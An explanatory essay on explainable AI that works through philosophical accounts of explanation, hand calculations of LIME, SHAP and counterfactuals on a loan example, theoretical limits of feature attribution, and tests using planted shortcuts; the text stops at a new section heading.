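*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that people who call neural networks unexplainable confuse explanation with understanding. It applies four established accounts of explanation to an 18-layer network that assesses breast density in mammograms. When a hospital used the network, its classifications into four categories matched those of experts 90% of the time.

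On Hempel's deductive account, the premises are the network's structure and all its weights, the numbers that encode the mammogram, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The classification follows by calculation. On Hempel's statistical account, the training procedure and data explain why the network is usually right. On Salmon's account, the explanation traces signals from neuron to neuron. On a newer account, one explains something by describing the parts of a mechanism and what they do, and here the parts are neurons and layers.

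They then argued that complexity never makes anything less explainable. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred laws that together entail that law. The longer deduction is still valid, but it is harder to follow. Complexity therefore reduces understanding, which requires that someone can grasp the explanation. They use "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into another that people can understand more easily.

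The lender's nine-number network partly supports this argument. The sums worked out earlier for the refused applicant are already a complete deduction, and no further information could make its conclusion more certain. But they answer neither the applicant's question nor the regulator's. The engineer can use them to look for a faulty step, but only because there are so few. For the mammogram network, she would get millions of multiplications with none singled out.

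The deduction also includes premises it doesn't need. Once neuron A outputs 0, the output neuron cannot reach its threshold, so the refusal follows regardless of neuron B's numbers. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone explains why salt dissolved in water and adds that a witch had put a spell on it. They concede that irrelevant premises make a deductive explanation worse, but hold that it is still an explanation. They also maintain that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. That is plausible for a network's accuracy over all inputs. But a list of all the weights can include many that made no difference to a single output, and people asking about that output mostly want to know which weights did.

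Páez replied that the claim is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, whether or not anyone can describe them, and false if it means a true text that people can produce, which is how Erasmus and colleagues use the word. One of his objections is that weights are not laws, because Hempel had ruled out as a law any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, and the description of a trained model is such a list. Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings would predict equally well.

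The objection about verification is weak when applied to the lender's own staff. The training data may not determine a unique set of weights, but the engineer has the file containing the weights and does not need to infer them from the data. The objection about laws is serious for Hempel's account, but the weights together define an output for every possible applicant, and Páez himself calls models "akin to a law of nature" because they cover infinitely many inputs. The objection about laws does not affect Woodward's account, which does not require them.

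In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya (2022) responded to Erasmus and colleagues using the unification account of explanation, which was not among the four they considered. Kitcher's version of that account makes economy part of explanation, so it is much harder on his view to maintain that complexity makes no difference.

### Do XAI methods produce explanations?

Erasmus and colleagues count a full description of a network as an explanation. Most XAI methods instead produce a simplified substitute for the network. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter argued in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) that these substitutes resemble scientific models more than explanations. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know it is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Someone who uses an approximation of a black box likewise needs to know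 where it is accurate, where it fails and where its accuracy is unknown. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that XAI researchers generally did not test their approximations properly or establish their limits.

In the loan example, the substitute rule "refuse everyone" matches the lender's model perfectly for applicants who earn between €1,100 and €2,900. The refused applicant's income is in this range. If she took the substitute for a description of the whole model, she would wrongly conclude that no improvement in her finances could help.

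Mittelstadt and colleagues saw some use in such approximations. They called them a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, which an expert can use to work out answers to what-if questions. An applicant needs the answers themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues urged the field to develop interactive methods that let people question and contest decisions.

Páez would drop the word "explanation" and speak of "understandable AI". He would judge whether people understand a system by how successfully they can use it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for explanations. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, she argues that the causal path through a network does not correspond to reasons that would justify the output, and that interpretability is only a means to ethical and trustworthy AI. A regulator concerned about discrimination might learn more from comparing the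 refusal rates of women and men than from an explanation of any single refusal, though the comparison would not tell an applicant why the model refused her.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation meant to help people judge whether a decision was justified need not be complete or faithful to the system's internal calculations. People usually explain official decisions in terms of beliefs and aims. They might say, for example, that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a rational player that wants to win. Zerilli argues that in many cases an explanation of a system is good enough if it is given in roughly these terms, as beliefs and aims, and allows people to track the system's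 behaviour.

The requirement to track behaviour is mainly what rules out false explanations here. The lender that cited low income for a refusal based on postcode could easily phrase its defence as a belief about who repays, but anyone who relied on that explanation would make wrong predictions, for instance about poor applicants from favoured postcodes. These errors become apparent only over many decisions, and an applicant usually sees only one.

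Buijsman had earlier applied Woodward's account to machine learning. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that the explanations are not strictly causal. A model is a mathematical object that many different computers can run, whereas the causal processes that Erasmus and colleagues describe take place in a particular machine. But outputs still depend on inputs, and the model itself depends on its training data. Facial recognition systems, for example, were much less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the training images showed people with lighter skin, and more representative data reduced the gap. So the relevant questions are still what-if questions, which people can usually answer by running the model on a different input.

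In practice, this changes little unless the software or hardware fails. If a faulty server sent a refusal to an applicant who met both thresholds, the model's rule would not explain the refusal, and we would have to look for a cause in the machine. Buijsman allows for this by requiring that the program have no bugs and the hardware work properly.

### Can a partly false explanation be valid?

Hempel required every premise of an explanation to be true. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argued that explanations of black boxes cannot meet this standard, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the resulting dilemma, taken from Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz. An account of a large network can be accurate but too complex to use, or simple enough to use but partly false.

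Scientists routinely use idealisations, which are partly false simplifications. Some philosophers regard these as mere tools for reaching a true explanation, while others hold that they can provide understanding themselves. Catherine Elgin, for example, asks only that a representation be "true enough" for the purpose at hand. Oh applies this view to explainable AI and accepts approximate explanations if people acknowledge their limits and test them against evidence.

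Whether a simplification is harmless depends on who is asking. Suppose the lender's income threshold is €2,980, but the lender rounds it to €3,000 in its explanation. The rounding makes almost no difference to someone who earns €2,000, who will still pass the income test if she follows the explanation. For someone who earns €2,990 and has debts of €12,000, the same rounding wrongly adds low income to the reasons for the refusal. The lender in Martens and colleagues' example that blames "employment stability" is wrong about what made the difference, so its explanation is an error rather than an idealisation.

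*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. By its definition, a substitute for a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and it recommends that experts verify a system's outputs instead of trying to explain them. But this definition leaves out approximations whose errors someone has measured. A lender that had checked its rounded threshold against the model could say exactly which applicants the threshold misleads.

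### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Scientists often want to explain a model because they hope to learn about the thing it predicts. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) distinguish explaining the model from explaining the thing it predicts. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein structures from amino acid sequences, but scientists cannot learn from its predictions why proteins fold as they do.

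Boge and Mosig illustrate the value of knowing why with the history of scurvy. The British navy gave its sailors lemons from 1797 because a naval surgeon had shown that they worked. For more than a century the remedy kept failing, partly because people boiled the juice or stored it in copper. The failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C. Boge and Mosig think XAI can help researchers find explanations of this kind, provided they turn its outputs into testable claims.

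*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that further tests are needed no matter how accurate a model is or how faithful an explanation is to it. Researchers establish accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its answers in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

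Their clearest example is a 2021 experiment by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training. An XAI method correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The explanation was faithful, but it presented markers and lung tissue in the same way, so the researchers had to know something about X-rays to see which of the two was spurious.

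Testing at more hospitals would not expose a shortcut that works everywhere. If sick patients always lay differently on the table from healthy ones, a network that relied on posture would make the same predictions for every real patient as one that relied on the lungs. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to create a case, for instance by adding signs of disease to the image of a patient lying the way healthy patients do. Even a model that was right about every possible input might calculate its answers in a way that has no counterpart in nature.

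Developers could respond by building the known causal structure into the model. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but only because the developers supplied the knowledge themselves. They conclude that faithful explanations of accurate models can suggest how nature might work, if other evidence makes the suggestion worth pursuing, but cannot establish that it works that way.

Their argument is about science, but it also applies to the loan. Even an accurate model and a faithful account of its two thresholds would not show the lender that low income *causes* people to default.

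### Where the accounts agree and differ

Since Hempel, philosophers have largely agreed on four conditions, although few of them state all four:

- An explanation should pick out what made a difference to the outcome. Erasmus and colleagues still count a deduction with irrelevant premises as an explanation, but as a worse one.
- It should run in the right direction, from income and debts to the refusal.
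- It should have implications for cases other than the one it explains, so that people can test it.
- It should not be false about what made the difference, even if it simplifies other things.

They continue to disagree about the following:

- whether an explanation needs a law, as Hempel thought, or only a generalisation that holds under some changes, as Woodward does
- whether it must cite causes, or whether mathematical dependence is enough
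- whether every part of it must be true
- whether it must describe a model's internal workings, or only allow people to track its behaviour
- whether something that its audience cannot understand is still an explanation

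## What the common methods calculate and what has been proved about them

Most philosophers of science think an explanation should identify what made a difference to the outcome. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, three widely used XAI methods, turn this idea into calculations that a reader can do by hand for the refused loan. The applicant earns €2,000 a month and owes €20,000. The model outputs 1 (approval) if monthly income is at least €3,000 and debts are at most €10,000, and 0 (refusal) otherwise.

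### LIME: a linear fit around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a linear surrogate to the model around a single input. The software makes many variants of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. It then chooses the numbers b, w₁, w₂ and so on that minimise the weighted squared error:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)]²

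Here z is a variant, f(z) is the model's output for z, and π(z) is the weight given to z. The explanation is the set of numbers w₁, w₂ and so on, one per feature.

Suppose the variants stay within €500 of the applicant's income and €5,000 of their debts. The model refuses all of them, so a function that is 0 everywhere fits perfectly, and both features get a score of 0. Anyone who took these scores literally would think that income and debts had nothing to do with the refusal.

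A wider neighbourhood gives a different answer. In one version of LIME, each feature either keeps the applicant's value or takes a replacement value. With replacements of €4,000 for income and €5,000 for debts, there are four variants, and the model approves only the one in which both features change. If all four count equally, keeping the applicant's income and keeping their debts each get −½. If each replacement halves a variant's weight, both numbers are −⅓ instead, and the applicant would probably never be told about the replacement values or the weights.

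The linear function also fits the model poorly. With equal weights, it predicts that replacing the income alone would raise the output by ½, but this would not change the actual model's output.

### SHAP: sharing out a difference

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses a formula from the 1950s by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley for dividing what a group of players achieves together. In SHAP, the players are the features. They share the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a reference, which can be one person or the average of many. The Shapley value of feature i is:

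φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others come from the reference. This is equivalent to switching the features from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, recording how much the output changes when i is switched, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

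The model approves a reference applicant with an income of €4,000 and debts of €5,000. Switching income first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and switching debts afterwards changes nothing more. If debts switch first, they account for the whole fall. Averaged over the two orders, income and debts each contribute −½, which adds up to the difference of −1 between the two outputs.

This is a fair division, but it is a poor guide to action, since changing either feature alone leaves the refusal in place. Another lender, which approves anyone who meets *either* condition, would also refuse this applicant. The Shapley values against the same reference would again be −½ and −½, because the output now falls when the second feature is switched, whichever feature that is. The two models have identical attributions for this applicant, although a higher income alone would be enough for approval only at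 the second lender.

The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of neighbourhood does in LIME. If the reference is someone with an income of €2,000 and debts of €5,000, whom the first lender also refuses, both values are 0 because there is no difference between the two decisions to divide. If the lender instead averages over past applicants and its rule approves 60% of them, both values are −0.3.

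Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each additional feature doubles the number of feature sets. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values from samples. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same applicant with different random seeds may produce different lists of important features.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search finds the input x′ that is closest to the applicant's input x and gets the desired output:

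minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = 1

Everyone the lender approves earns at least €3,000 and owes at most €10,000. The closest approved person has exactly these figures, however we weigh income against debt, so the search finds that both income and debt must change.

| Method | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, four equally weighted variants | −½ | −½ |
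| SHAP, reference with €4,000 and €5,000 | −½ | −½ |
| SHAP, reference with €2,000 and €5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual search | Raise to €3,000 | Cut to €10,000 |

The counterfactual is the only result here that the applicant could use. But at the lender that requires only one condition, the applicant could either earn €1,000 more or owe €10,000 less, and whoever chooses the distance measure decides which option the applicant hears about. Counterfactuals can also reveal a threshold that a bank regards as proprietary, as Martens and colleagues note.

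### Why an attribution can be worth no more than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the reference. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the reference to the input.

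Suppose someone wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and has only the attribution to go on. Let *specificity* be the probability that they answer correctly when the score would rise, and *sensitivity* the probability that they answer correctly when it would fall, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any way of drawing conclusions from its output, the theorem establishes that:

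specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rise" gives 1 + 0 = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

Three models that score applicants on income alone show why:

| Model | Score at €2,000 | Score at €2,100 | Score at €4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 50 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the reference's. For an applicant with €2,000 and a reference with €4,000, the attribution is 0 in all three models, although €100 more would help the applicant in A, make no difference in B and hurt in C. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model with both, because its outputs further away can be chosen to produce that attribution.

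The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include ones flexible enough to show whichever behaviour is in question near the applicant and be piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Someone who already knew that the lender used a two-threshold rule could infer more from an attribution.

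Researchers do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. In one study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested typical cases, because a worst-case theorem might matter little if bad cases were rare. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the model's plain gradient (its slope at the input) sometimes did much better than that on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

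Every method Bilodeau and colleagues studied gives the right answer if the model is linear. The gradient is also reliable for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs, which always works with enough runs if there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in ten features could move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but a lender could test the effect of income alone with very few.

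*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for local explanations more broadly. If people know little about a model in advance, they learn nothing new about its behaviour from common explanations. The explanations become informative once people can assume that the model is simple or that small changes to the input have little effect.

### No approximation is accurate everywhere

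LIME produced two explanations for the loan because it used two neighbourhoods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found that eight popular methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, all fit a linear function to the model. The methods differ only in which variants of the input they use (the neighbourhood) and how they measure the error, which helps explain why they often disagree about the same case.

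Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns errors outside the chosen neighbourhood. Take the linear function whose largest error over all possible inputs is as small as possible, and call that error d. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the loan, d is about ½, because the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the thresholds and a linear function cannot jump. The flat function from the narrow version of LIME is exactly right around the refused applicant, but it is wrong by 1 for someone with an income of €4,000 and debts of €5,000.

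The theorem requires little more than an error measure that is zero only when the two functions agree. It imposes no limit when d is 0, that is, when the model is itself as simple as the functions used to explain it, because a single explanation can then be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case as a minimum test, since a good method should recover such a model exactly.

The theorem is not surprising, since few people would expect a straight line to match a complicated function everywhere, but it supports Mittelstadt and colleagues' point that people need to know where an approximation is accurate. They cannot learn this from "income: −½" alone.

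### Shapley values and relevance

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. The refused applicant has two abductive explanations, {income} and {debts}, because either value alone guarantees a refusal, so both features are relevant.

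Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small model for which Shapley values and relevance come apart:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 0 | 0 | −½ |

When both features are 1, the output is 1, and the first feature guarantees this on its own, so the second is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is ¾. Fixing the first feature at 1 raises the average by ¼ to 1, and then fixing the second at 1 changes nothing. In the opposite order, fixing the second feature raises the average by ½ to 1¼, and fixing the first lowers it by ¼ to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives a Shapley value of (¼ − ¼)/2 = 0 for the first feature, which guarantees the output, and (0 + ½)/2 = ¼ for the second, which is irrelevant.

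*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models with misleading Shapley values, so the problem is not limited to models whose output jumps suddenly. These results concern exact Shapley values, so they are not caused by estimation errors.

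The proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four variables, with every input equally likely. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. But this happened for only about 10% of individual inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked above all others for fewer than 0.2%. Trained models may also behave quite differently from the full set of possible functions.

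A defender of SHAP could say that its values measure how much each feature shifts the expected output. In the small model, learning that the second feature is 1 does raise the expected output. This is reasonable to measure, but people who ask why they got a result usually want to know what determined it.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé et al., 2024) traces the problem to the choice of v(S) and proposes a replacement that sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In the small model, the first feature now gets 1 and the second 0. For the refused loan, income and debts get ½ each, and no reference applicant is needed. But they also get ½ each at the lender that requires only one of the two conditions. The corrected scores show which features are relevant, but not whether the applicant has to change one of them or both.

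### Features that help without being informative

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about whether its decision was sound. Suppose a lender wants to estimate an applicant's regular income, y. It knows the total that the employer pays each month, x₁, which includes refunds of travel expenses, d. It also knows the refunds separately, as x₂:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Assume that the refunds are independent of income, so x₂ by itself carries no information about y. The total by itself is too high by d. Together, the two give the exact answer:

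x₁ − x₂ = (y + d) − d = y

The perfect predictor therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because a model can use it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same two equations to analyse XAI methods. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues note in *Feature salience* (2026) that an optimal model has to use suppressors.

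Say an applicant receives €3,200 a month, of which €1,200 is refunds. The model correctly estimates an income of €2,000. The reference is someone who receives €4,100, including €100 in refunds, and so has an income of €4,000. The Shapley values are −€900 for the total and −€1,100 for the refunds. The model subtracts refunds because they are not income, and if it didn't, it would overestimate the income of everyone who gets them. But an applicant who saw these Shapley values might well complain, wrongly, that the lender penalises people who travel for work.

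If the total had not included refunds, the same weight of −1 would be a mistake, and the model really would penalise people for travelling. The weights and attributions would be the same in both cases, so someone who has only the attribution cannot tell a sound correction from an unfair penalty, or show that the decision was wrong. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the opposite error, in which a doctor sees that something unrelated to the disease is very important to a model's output and wrongly concludes that the model is untrustworthy.

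*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that counterfactuals have the same weakness. The lender's model would have estimated an income of €3,000 if the total had been the same and refunds had been only €200. But if the employer had actually refunded €1,000 less, the total would also have been €1,000 lower, and the estimate would still be €2,000.

Whether giving weight to a suppressor is an error depends on the question being asked. Critics of current methods argue that an important feature must have a statistical association with the thing the model predicts. That requirement is sensible for someone who wants to learn about incomes, but too strict for someone who wants to know how the model arrived at its number, because changing x₂ changes the output. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a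 correction that reduces the weight LIME and similar methods give to suppressors. The correction would help someone learn about incomes, but it could hide part of how the model arrived at its number.

### What causal knowledge adds

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain suppression with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their example, the patient's blood glucose is:

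G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. Ignoring noise, a glucose value of 125 fits both a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate (85 + 40) and a patient with diabetes who ate none (85 + 40). A large breakfast makes diabetes less likely *once the glucose value is known*, because the breakfast could account for the value. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative Shapley value, which looks as if a big breakfast protected people from diabetes.

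Statisticians call this collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both affect glucose, so holding glucose fixed creates an association between them. Data alone are not enough to remove the bias, because they generally do not show which variable causes which.

Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, requires a diagram of what causes what. The ordinary formula treats the other features as observations, whereas cc-Shapley calculates what would happen if someone *set* them to their values. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 125 directly, the doctor would learn nothing about diabetes from the size of the breakfast. Carbohydrates therefore get a score of 0, and their usefulness is added to the score for glucose, which they help to interpret. For the lender, the diagram would need to show that the refunds are part of the total.

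However, cc-Shapley needs someone to supply the causal diagram, which often takes expert knowledge, and it assumes that the diagram is right and leaves out no common causes. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of features, so it does not yet scale beyond small problems. It does not work directly for images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next. It measures how features relate to diabetes rather than how a given model uses them, so it cannot replace a faithful account of the model.

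### Explanations with a logical guarantee

Abductive explanations are useful by themselves because each comes with a proof. For the refused applicant, the two explanations are that an income of €2,000 guarantees a refusal whatever the debts, and that debts of €20,000 guarantee a refusal whatever the income. Their counterpart is the *contrastive explanation*, a smallest set of features whose change could alter the output. It must include at least one feature from every abductive explanation, because an abductive explanation whose features all stay the same still guarantees the output. The applicant can therefore tell that both income and debts must change to get a different decision.

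At the lender that requires only one condition, only the two values together guarantee a refusal, so changing either one is enough to reverse it. Abductive explanations therefore distinguish the two lenders, which Shapley values do not. They do not give the thresholds, so the applicant learns that an income of €2,000 is too low, but not that €3,000 would be enough.

An algorithm can find such an explanation quickly for some types of model, but the problem is computationally hard for random forests and neural networks. Standard programs test the features one after another, and each test is slow. They cannot save time by testing every feature separately and then letting all those that pass vary at once. In the loan example, the refusal holds if either the income or the debts vary while the other stays the same, but it may no longer hold if both vary.

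*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by calculating cautious bounds on how much groups of features can change a network's output. For a network that recognises traffic signs, the program took 7.4 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for the best earlier program. But the explanations still contained 322 features on average, too many for a person to take in. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports more general explanations and gains, often of several orders of magnitude, but leaves convolutional networks, a standard type for images, to future work.

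FAME's guarantees also cover only a small region around the input. For the traffic signs, they hold as long as no other input value changes by more than 0.01. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this restriction as giving up global validity for speed. The restriction can also bring back LIME's problem. The model refuses everyone within €500 of the applicant's income and €5,000 of their debts, so the smallest set of features that guarantees a refusal in this region is the empty set, which is correct but doesn't explain the refusal.

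### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin argued that a completely faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. In 2019 she proposed that organisations stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees or scoring systems with a few points. The lender's two-threshold rule is one example. The explanation of such a model is the calculation itself, so it cannot be unfaithful. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that simpler models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income and debts.

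The mathematical results support part of her case. Attributions are exact for linear models, and an approximation can match a model on every input only if the model is as simple as the approximation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* goes further and conjectures that a model has useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is simple, which would make post-hoc explanations most dependable for the simple models that least need explaining.

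Each lender has to test on its own data whether a simple model is accurate enough. A short list of rules about single pixels is unlikely to recognise a traffic sign, because single pixels mean little by themselves. Readable models also make it harder for a lender to keep its thresholds secret, since publishing the whole rule reveals all of them, while a single counterfactual might reveal only one.

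Using a simple model does not solve the suppressor problem either. An applicant can follow the formula x₁ − x₂ and see that €3,200 minus €1,200 is €2,000. But the applicant still has to know that the total includes the refunds to judge whether subtracting them is right.

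## Tests where the right explanation is known

The correct explanation is known for the lender's short rule, but nobody has one for a trained network with millions of weights, so there is nothing to compare a method's output with. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) call this the ground-truth problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that asking experts does not solve it. A radiologist might reject a correct explanation because the model uses a pattern that doctors do not know about yet, or accept a wrong one because it happens to highlight the tumour.

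Researchers therefore build data or models for which they know at least part of the right answer in advance.

### Randomising the network

One test requires only that an explanation change when the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which are feature attributions shown as pictures that highlight an image's important pixels. They replaced the weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original.

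The maps from the plain gradient changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed the same however many layers had random weights. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, but the correlation between the old and new values, with signs included, fell to zero almost immediately.

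Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess the labels of new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look plausible to anyone unaware of the shuffling. Some of the saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

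A method can pass this test without explaining anything, however. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise scores extremely well, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. A faithful method can also score badly. If the lower layers of a network ignore a feature, it stays irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. In the lender's network, neurons A and B do not receive the applicant's name, so a faithful explanation would give the name a score of 0 whatever weights the output neuron had.

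Binder and colleagues hid parts of the image and checked how the output changed. On this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat several gradient methods, although it does badly on randomisation tests. They concluded that randomisation tests cannot rank methods. They did not dispute that a good method should respond to a network's weights, so a method whose maps never change when the weights do still has a serious defect.

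### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also train a network on data with an obvious shortcut, so that they know what it relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of children's hands, from which a network estimates bone age. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other images made the network place more than 85% of them in that group. They compared these networks with ones where the figure was below 10%.

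When a network relies on a tag in an image, the right explanation highlights only the tag. The table gives the average similarity between that ideal map and the maps from four methods. A value of 1 means the maps are identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity, and above 0.75 is high.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
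| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The methods find the tag when the network relies on it, but they also highlight it when the network does not, so an engineer who trusted them would raise many false alarms. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods detected it reliably.

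An engineer looking for an unknown shortcut may not have a tagged image. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods would not reveal the tag in that situation. In a study with 200 people, participants clearly rejected the faulty networks only when they used TCAV and the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. TCAV measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag".

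*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It measures how much information explanations contain about whether a network relies on a shortcut, and finds a significant amount even when the shortcut isn't specified. The two results are compatible, because explanations of faulty and sound networks may differ in ways that a statistical test can detect but a person looking at a few images would miss.

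TCAV did less well in a later test. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained networks with a planted shortcut at four rates. As the rate rose, the networks became less accurate on clean images, which suggests that they relied less on real features of the images. The importance that a method assigns to real concepts should fall with this accuracy. TCAV's scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on either of two image collections (0.27 on one and −0.42 on the other). With only four rates, the test could easily miss a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to treat a TCAV score as a measure of how much a network relies on a concept.

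Tests with shortcuts in text gave similarly uneven results. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) planted words that revealed the right category and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highest. Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that researchers had considered too simplistic worked remarkably well for the language model BERT.

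*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a successful test on classifiers that use an image and a text together. It calculated how much each contributed to an output. A planted marker in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a planted line of text raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. Flagging inputs with unusual shares detected 81% of the text shortcuts, while wrongly flagging 4.4% of ordinary inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. However, these shortcuts largely determined the classifiers' decisions, and one that shifted the shares by only a few points would be much harder to detect.

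### Shapes hidden in noise

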